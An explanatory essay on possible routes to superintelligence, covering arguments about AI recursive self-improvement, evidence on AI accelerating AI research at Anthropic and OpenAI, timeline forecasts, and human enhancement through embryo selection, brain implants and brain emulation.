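Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a human might show in s. The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by choosing at random. If 5 behaviours out of 100 would be human-like, random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to beat that by the margin ε(n). The margin can shrink as n, the length of a situation's description, grows,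 but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Her method doesn't have to find such a program every time. These requirements are very weak, so it would be remarkable if she could not meet them.

The proof tries to show that she can't by connecting her task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for her task.
2. The puzzle consists of strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label that is also 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to work out which.
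3. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and give them to Ingenia's method.
4. Test the program it produces on new strings. If the program clearly beats a coin, a perfect predictor exists. If it doesn't, there is none.
5. Ingenia's method has therefore solved the puzzle quickly. But the puzzle is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Most computer scientists believe that there isn't one, so Ingenia's method can't exist either.

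Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" at best and say that the impressive performance of current ones cannot scale up.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the mistake in the third step. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the strings in the puzzle can follow almost any pattern that a fast program could generate. A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and still be useless at learning these strings. Children, for instance, learn their native language from examples but could not learn to break an arbitrary cipher that way.

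Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. Chess players, for example, follow the rules of chess, which excludes most of the patterns that the puzzle allows. If Ingenia's method has to work on every pattern, the proof is valid, but it only shows that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof's reasoning would rule out things machines can already do. Its steps all look the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large image collection, yet a neural network learned to classify those photographs in 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that no machine can learn the trivial task of telling dark images from bright ones.

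A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, and nobody has one. It would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method better at some patterns than others. The 2012 network succeeded partly because its design suited images. One could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people with pencil and paper can carry out very complicated procedures, including ciphers. Guerzhoy replies that if the data include their intermediate steps, the procedure may become easy to learn. If the data leave out both those steps and a secret key, no one should expect a learner to succeed, and we would learn little about intelligence from its failure.

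Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as it stands, though he doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn to think like humans. Even a sound version of the proof would apply only to learning human-like behaviour from examples of human behaviour. It would not apply to a chess program that learns by playing against itself, or to an emulation based on a brain scan. A machine could also surpass humans without resembling them.

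### Is intelligence a single scale?

In 2017 the writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. The same year, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems and depends heavily on a body, an environment and a culture. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) discuss the related view that intelligence is a messy bundle of rules of thumb, each suited to its own task. They reply that a machine that had mastered all of ours would still be dangerous.

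Kelly is right that there may be no sensible way to combine all mental abilities into one number. But a superintelligence only has to beat the best humans by a wide margin in virtually every domain, which doesn't require a total score. An athlete who wins all ten events of a decathlon is the best competitor under any reasonable scoring system. The choice of system can change the result only if different athletes win different events.

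The objection is a bigger problem for the intelligence explosion. Chalmers tries to restate his argument without assuming that intelligence is one thing. He needs an ability, such as programming, that systems can use to create other systems that are better at it, and improving that ability must also improve others. Better programming might well bring better science, but it is less likely to bring wisdom or happiness. He suggests that a system might at least become better at creating other systems with the abilities it lacks. How closely these abilities are linked in machines is an open question, and humans may be a poor guide. If the abilities are mostly separate, AI might become superhuman in one domain after another, over a long period, instead of in all of them at once.

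### Does intelligence have a ceiling?

Even if machines can surpass human intelligence, they might not be able to surpass it by much. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) illustrates this with games. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, a player who never lost would be as intelligent as possible, so a superintelligence could do no better than a careful child. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no computer can search every line of play to find it, so chess players can keep improving without ever playing perfectly.

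Hutter thinks intelligence may have an upper limit in the real world, as it does in chess, although the real world is much richer. He treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scores any agent between 0 and 1 by averaging its performance over all the environments it might face, with more weight on simple ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. No real computer can run AIXI, but better machines could get ever closer to it.

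How much a machine gains from being more intelligent depends on the task. In weather forecasting it would soon gain very little, because the atmosphere is chaotic and tiny errors in measuring its present state grow rapidly. If the errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. In the real atmosphere the smallest errors grow faster than that, so the benefit would be smaller still. A superintelligence with the same measurements as today's forecasters could improve their models, but it couldn't work out what the instruments had failed to record. It might do more good by designing buildings that survive storms.

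In mathematics, a good idea can help more than a large increase in data or computing power. For example, engineers often need to break a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. For a signal with a million measurements, the obvious method takes about a trillion steps. The fast Fourier transform gets the same answer in about 20 million, 50,000 times fewer. Nobody knows how many similar shortcuts humans have yet to find.

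Hutter doubts that humans are close to the upper limit of intelligence, but he can't rule it out. He sees no good reason why we should be, since dogs are more intelligent than worms and humans are more intelligent than dogs. He also points out that if two very intelligent agents compete for the same thing, the slightly more intelligent one could win all of it, much as a sprinter can win a race by a hundredth of a second.

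## Could today's AI grow into a superintelligence by improving itself?

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, is the feedback loop behind I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. AI companies already use AI for much of their research, so a loop of this kind exists, but nobody has settled how strong it is. Each improvement makes AI a better researcher, but it may also use up the easier discoveries and leave harder ones.

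### What AI could do in late 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete about half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models, the horizon has doubled roughly every four months. By May 2026 the test's tasks were too short for those models, and METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR had to estimate how long people would need for the added tasks, so the newest readings are less certain than the early ones.

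AI is strongest where a computer can check the answer. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's AI system Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, and Claude helped cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is one commentator's account, and mathematicians would still need to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis.

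Today's AI models are weak at judgement, which research depends on heavily because someone has to choose what to work on. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests from METR's update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Companies also find judgement hard to train, since it may take months to learn whether a choice was good.

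### How strong must the feedback be?

A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much it can do with a given amount of computing power. Let R be all the research effort that has gone into it so far, and suppose that

A = Rʳ

Here r is the number of times the software doubles when total research effort doubles. A low r means that discoveries quickly get harder.

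While humans do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software also means more research effort per day. If effort per day is proportional to A, then R grows at a rate proportional to Rʳ, and each doubling of A takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. Each doubling takes about 21% less time than the last at r = 1.5, and about 35% more at r = 0.7. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

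| r | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.5 months | 4.8 months | 1.5 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 16 months | 39 months | 14.5 years |

At r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. Physical limits would stop any real system well before it reached infinitely many, though its software might improve enormously first. At r = 0.7, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

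Researchers estimate r by comparing past gains in software with the effort behind them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that the computing needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, which means software efficiency doubled about nine and a half times. If total research effort doubled six times over the same years, r would be about 1.6, but if it doubled 13 times, r would be about 0.7. Outsiders can't easily tell which is closer. Cunningham and colleagues say the biggest unknowns include how fast software efficiency is growing inside AI companies and how those companies divide their research spending.

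The best-known case for a high r is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which Eth and Davidson argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Davidson and Houlden then modelled the speed of such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. Both papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so neither independently confirms the other. The historical record also suggests that any acceleration would depend heavily on AI's contribution. Cunningham and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson among the studies that find software progress would not accelerate by itself with a fixed number of human researchers.

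Cunningham and colleagues extend the model to cover partial automation. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff and computing power, if

ε(self) + ε(research, capability) × ε(capability, software) > 1

The first term measures how existing software affects the pace of new improvements, and it is negative if discoveries get harder. The product measures the feedback through AI itself, in which better software makes AI more capable and that speeds up research. In the simple model, the first term equals 1 − 1/r and the product equals 1, so the total exceeds 1 exactly when r does. At r = 1.5, the total is 1.33. But if people still do part of the research, so that a 1% rise in AI's capability speeds it up by only 0.5%, the total falls to 0.83 and progress slows. An r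 above 1 is therefore not enough to guarantee accelerating progress while AI only assists human researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated when acceleration would sustain itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculated that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Judging by how much AI reportedly helps engineers, the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Epoch AI puts recent progress at about 14 points a year. At that pace, a gain of 9% a point would make research about 3.3 times as productive after a year, while 15% a point would make it about seven times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the self-improvement loops were "not currently strong enough" but seemed to be strengthening. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation,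 and it does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Could a shortage of chips break the loop?

AI research requires experiments that need chips to run. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six weeks of thinking and programming and four weeks of waiting for experiments to run. An AI that did the thinking and programming 12 times faster would cut the project to four and a half weeks, making it about 2.2 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could make it no more than 2.5 times as fast.

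Cunningham and colleagues call this a bottleneck. The bottleneck is severe if AI capability and computing power for experiments are strong complements, meaning that more of one helps little without more of the other. Human labour could also be a bottleneck if AI lacked the "taste" to choose good ideas. A lack of high-quality data might be another, although some researchers think most improvements in algorithms also make better use of data.

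Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have already made experiments and training runs more efficient. In the example, the four weeks of waiting would shrink too, even with the same chips. This is a good reply if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size. But if they need experiments nearly as large as the newest models, they will have to use the saved computing power for larger experiments, and the wait will remain.

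Each round of self-improvement also takes time, because an improvement has to be trained, tested and adopted by researchers before it can speed up further work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this delay as a separate quantity from the strength of the feedback and the rate at which further progress gets harder. If each round took a year, even strong feedback would take years to produce dramatic results.

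### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad criticises what he calls the singularity hypothesis, which holds that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He finds the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion implausible, and he thinks Bostrom's and Chalmers's defences of the hypothesis both fail.

One reason for doubt is that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep up steady progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that the elasticity of new ideas with respect to existing ones is well below 1 in these fields. AI differs in that a company can run another copy of an AI researcher as soon as it has the chips, while the human researchers those industries relied on take decades to raise and educate. But this only helps if the extra researchers find improvements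 faster than the improvements get harder to find, which again means an r above 1.

A self-improvement loop that accelerates at first may later slow down, because the elasticities can change as the easy improvements run out or some input becomes scarce. Defenders of an explosion can accept this, since they need the loop to last only until AI is far more capable than humans, and today's software may be a long way from its limits.

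AI might also improve itself only in narrow ways. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making a training program run faster, from the broad ones that matter across the economy. A system that improved only its narrow capabilities might become brilliant at optimising AI software but remain poor at medicine or politics. Chalmers suggests that such a system could create others with the abilities it lacks. He may be right, but the weak results on judgement suggest that this won't happen automatically.

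Thorstad's criticism is strongest against the words "quickly" and "orders of magnitude", but superintelligence requires neither. Even if Thorstad is right about the explosion, AI that kept improving at a steady pace, with growing investment, could still end up well ahead of the best humans.

### Evidence from Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main finding, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's version of the Epoch index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) shows the pace rising from about 15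 points a year to about 29.

METR was confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in Anthropic's training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of it by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered more at the start. People still ran the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The figure of 1.4 fits the writer Ramez Naam's suggestion, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that Anthropic accelerated largely because it was catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.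 According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautioned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. METR added that its figure could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research. It saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

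Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic but said it was hard to tell by how much.

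In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure, estimating that its newest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May, partly for its sample size and framing, and partly because people find it hard to judge such things accurately. Even if the staff's answers were accurate, the overall pace of progress might only have doubled, since a person who works 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments. In the ten-week project above, working 12 times faster made the whole project only 2.2 times faster.

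Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. It reported 26% for August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but its own models produced the ratings. Its safety policy has a separate threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was giving her own opinion.

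A doubled pace would not be self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even with the number of staff and chips held constant. Nobody has run that experiment. Anthropic's results show at most that AI now contributes a lot while the other inputs keep growing.

### Evidence from OpenAI, and from ordinary work

OpenAI has published more of its data, which show less dramatic results. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the rise may have come from researchers changing which tasks they gave the agents. In October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems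 that run finished models.

People still supplied most of the main ideas. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), staff working on safety and on the later stages of training credited humans with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor. Some staff working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas with an agent. OpenAI's rate of progress has not doubled, either. On its internal version of the Epoch index, it has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the field. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November OpenAI nevertheless classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first public release to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

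Naam uses figures like these to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He finds that on real work inside the companies, AI can handle tasks with 80% success only up to a length of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Forecasts that convert scores on the Epoch index into time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Benchmarks also favour tidy tasks with clear answers.

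If the gap between benchmark and real-world performance stayed at a factor of 33, it would only delay progress by about a year and a half, assuming one doubling every 3.6 months. But Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. If he is right, forecasts that extend the benchmark trend are wrong about the speed of progress as well as the starting point.

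Requiring an 80% success rate does make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task, and a researcher takes 20 minutes to check the result and does the task herself if the agent has failed. This takes her just under two hours on average, instead of three. An unreliable agent can therefore speed up research if its work is quick to check. But checking whether it chose a good research direction may take months, in which case it no longer saves time.

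### When might it happen?

In 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even the forecaster among them who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

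METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is roughly the result of attributing 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November 2026 was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

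| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's ratings of automation | late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, restricted to cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

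Several of these methods rely on the same recent data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, there weren't something close to one by the end of 2028. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year. Naam's data suggest slower progress.

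These forecasters disagree partly because they use different measures. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They came to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, though these also have problems when they rely on programmers' own reports.

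Small differences in assumed growth also change forecasts substantially. Suppose, for illustration, that a superhuman researcher is 40 index points away. Getting there would take two years and eight months at Anthropic's old pace of 15 points a year, about 17 months at 29 points a year, and just under 12 months if that faster pace itself doubled every year. Forecasters who start from the same chart can therefore differ by more than a year and a half, depending on whether they think the recent acceleration is real and will continue. If progress has really sped up by a factor of 1.4, as METR found when it included other companies' models, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then AI has sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.3, and the AI Futures Project's main reason for moving its forecast to 2027 is much weaker.

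## Could humans themselves become superintelligent?

The first superintelligence could be an enhanced human rather than an AI. People could try to raise human intelligence by choosing or editing their children's genes, connecting brains to computers, or copying brains into computers. Early versions of all three methods exist, but none has yet made anyone more intelligent than the smartest unaltered humans, and all are developing more slowly than AI.

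### Choosing embryos

In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs and usually transfers one embryo to the womb. To select for intelligence, it would take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny predicted effects of thousands of genetic variants. It would then transfer the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over picking at random is

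gain = k(n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among the embryos, and k(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n embryos lies above the average. k(n) is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase in embryos adds less than the one before.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed that predicted IQ varies among sibling embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which gives a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten. The standard deviation would be 7.5 if genes explained half the variation in IQ, half of that genetic variation occurred between siblings, and the genetic score captured all of it. Real scores capture much less. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis of data from 2016 and 2017, put the maximum gain from scores that use common variants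 at 9 points, and the gain from the best score then available at about 3. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* later estimated an upper bound of 6 points, and noted that existing IQ scores are much less accurate than its calculation assumed.

The table extends each estimate for ten embryos to other numbers, using the formula above.

| Embryos | Shulman and Bostrom | Ceiling for common variants | Later upper bound | Best score in 2016 |
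|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 19.0 | 12.6 | 6.3 |

Even the figures in the last column are too high for real patients, who typically have about five embryos. The best embryo may also not survive freezing or may fail to implant. With these losses included, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points for two groups of IVF patients, at least 17 times smaller than Shulman and Bostrom's figure for ten embryos.

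Clinics in some countries offer polygenic screening of embryos for disease risk, according to the review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*. But *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls the method experimental and says most of the data come from modelling rather than from children born after screening. The first of these children was born in 2020, so nobody can yet check the predictions against adult intelligence.

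Gains could add up over generations. The most intelligent of eight billion people would score about 95 points above average if IQ followed a perfect bell curve. At 11.5 points a generation, the descendants of an average couple would pass that level in nine generations, or about 225 years. At 6 points, it would take 16 generations, or about 400 years. Both estimates are optimistic, because a selected child who has children with an unselected partner passes on only half the gain, and the remaining variation shrinks as the useful variants become common. Descendants who just passed that level would also fall short of superintelligence, which requires exceeding the most intelligent humans by a wide margin.

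### Faster genetic methods

Iterated embryo selection would run many generations of selection in a laboratory. Technicians would turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine them into embryos, pick the best, turn those back into stem cells and start again. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that a dozen rounds might take about a year once researchers can control every step in human cells. They can't yet, and according to the same analysis the method may not be feasible for decades. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that ordinary selection would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years, but that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could allow "very large changes".

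The size of any gain in intelligence is hard to predict. Researchers calculate polygenic scores using data from people who already exist, so predicting intelligence from a score far outside their range requires extrapolation. The effect of a combination of genetic variants that nobody has ever had might differ from the sum of their individual effects.

Gene editing could introduce variants that neither parent carries. However, it requires knowing which variants cause higher intelligence, and these are mostly unknown, whereas a polygenic score can use variants that are only correlated with it. Each edit would also add very little and could damage the cell. Cloning an outstanding person would avoid these problems, but the clone would have the same genes as someone who has already lived, so their intelligence could not be expected to exceed the human range.

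All these methods also produce babies. A child conceived in 2027 would probably not start a research career until about 2050.

### Brain implants

A brain-computer interface records signals from the brain and turns them into commands for a machine. The best-known implant comes from Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, and has 1,024 electrodes. Infostart's *Csodát tett Elon Musk agychipje a lebénult sportolónál* (2026) describes how a surgical robot placed them about 4 millimetres deep in the brain of Sebastian Gomez-Pena, a medical student paralysed from the neck down. The electrodes sit in the area that controls the hand. When he thinks about moving his hand, software works out the intended movement and moves a cursor on a screen.

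Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. By then, Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, which could support an application to sell the device. According to the company's own figures, collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), several participants have reached the range of an able-bodied person using a mouse, about 8 to 10 bits a second. Ten bits a second is equivalent to picking one of 1,024 options every second. Some participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Other devices decode attempted speech, and Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, says people now use them at home at speeds approaching natural conversation.

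For someone who can't move or speak, this is an enormous improvement. But these figures measure how well participants control a device. An able-bodied person with the same implant would gain little more than another way to control a computer, because the implant picks up decisions the brain has already made and doesn't improve them.

Implants could also send information into the brain. Neuralink plans to treat blindness by passing camera images to the visual cortex. This too would restore a function that most people have, and healthy eyes already take in far more than anyone can think about. To raise intelligence, an implant would have to improve memory or reasoning. Engineers don't know how to build one, because the brain has about 84 million neurons for every electrode and there is no good account of how it represents an abstract idea.

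### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would move the mind to a computer, where engineers could speed it up, copy it or alter it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three parts. First, researchers record the activity of neurons in a living brain. Second, they chemically preserve a brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron and connection. The result is a wiring diagram called a connectome. Finally, they build a computer model with that wiring and adjust it until it behaves like the recorded brain.

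An emulation has to produce the right behaviour for the same internal reasons as the original. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make up an answer.

Mapping has got much further in small animals than in large ones:

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Largest map showing individual connections |
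|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | the whole brain |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain |

The mouse sample contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a fly's entire brain. The human sample contains about 16,000 cells, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord came out in September 2026. It contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The nerve cord carries signals to the muscles, so modellers can now try to connect a simulated brain to a simulated body.

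Hobbyists soon posted videos of the virtual fly playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensing to acting, and one could play only the music track it had learned. A connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or each cell's electrical properties. The start-up Eon Systems had claimed in March to have linked a complete fly emulation to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon's published brain model came from a 2024 paper, and the company had not released the new part, the link to the body.

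In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons describes the closest thing yet to a model of a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. The researchers had no human connectome, so they guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and the model is therefore not a copy of anyone's brain. They also gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the connections it should have.

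Hardware is therefore less of an obstacle than data. Checking each neuron in the human sample took over 3.5 hours, and at that rate a whole brain would take about 150 million working years. Google's tracing software PATHFINDER cuts this work about 80-fold, which would still leave nearly two million working years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost of mapping a neuron, once over $16,000, will fall to about $1 by 2030. A human connectome would then cost around $86 billion.

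Recording activity is harder still, because it requires a living brain. The best recordings capture about half of the 302 neurons in a tiny worm. For larger brains, researchers hope to infer what neurons do from their structure and molecules, but nobody knows how well that will work. Most models also leave out the changes in connections that allow a brain to learn. Without these changes, an emulation might hold a short conversation but be unable to remember it the next day.

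Schons thinks a good emulation of a fly or a young fish could arrive within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars. He calls these estimates optimistic and says the human one could be off by 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would not preserve anyone's memories or personality. (Whether an upload of one individual would be the same person is a separate question.)

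A perfect emulation of an average person would be no more intelligent than that person. It could become superintelligent if engineers ran it much faster or improved its design, and design changes would be easier to test in software than in living tissue. The first emulations would be too expensive to speed up or experiment on in this way. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online essay written with help from an AI model, estimates that one emulation running at normal human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly for their memory. At its central estimate of 20,000 chips per emulation, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations.

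### Merging with machines

Some technologists think people should merge with AI instead of competing with it. In *The Merge*, Vance describes this merge as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one, and says Musk believes Neuralink's first patient may foreshadow it. Sam Altman argued in a 2017 blog post that a merge is probably humanity's best case, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. He used "merge" loosely, to include even a close friendship with a chatbot.

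In Musk's version, a faster connection to computers should help people keep up, because they type and speak slowly by comparison. But the brain would still think at the same speed. Suppose an AI takes ten seconds to prepare a plan and its human partner takes 50 seconds to understand and approve it. An AI a thousand times faster would cut the total from 60 seconds to just over 50. A rival who used the same AI without a human partner would be about 5,000 times faster. An implant that delivered the plan instantly wouldn't help much, because the human would still spend most of the 50 seconds understanding it.

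Supporters can reply that the human doesn't need to follow every step. She could supply the goals and leave the thinking to the machine, much as hunger sets a goal and the rest of the brain works out how to get food. Such a pair might achieve superhuman things, but the superintelligent part would be the AI. The human would benefit only as long as the AI kept serving her goals, so such a merge depends on alignment as much as an ordinary ASI does. Replacing the slow biological parts with electronics would remove the delay, but would also make the merge a gradual form of uploading, with most of the same unsolved problems.

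### Which would come first?

Even on optimistic assumptions about emulation and genetic selection, AI looks like the faster route. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless development is deliberately slowed. If that forecast is 15 years too early, the AI would still arrive before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, and before a child selected as an embryo in 2027 had finished a doctorate.

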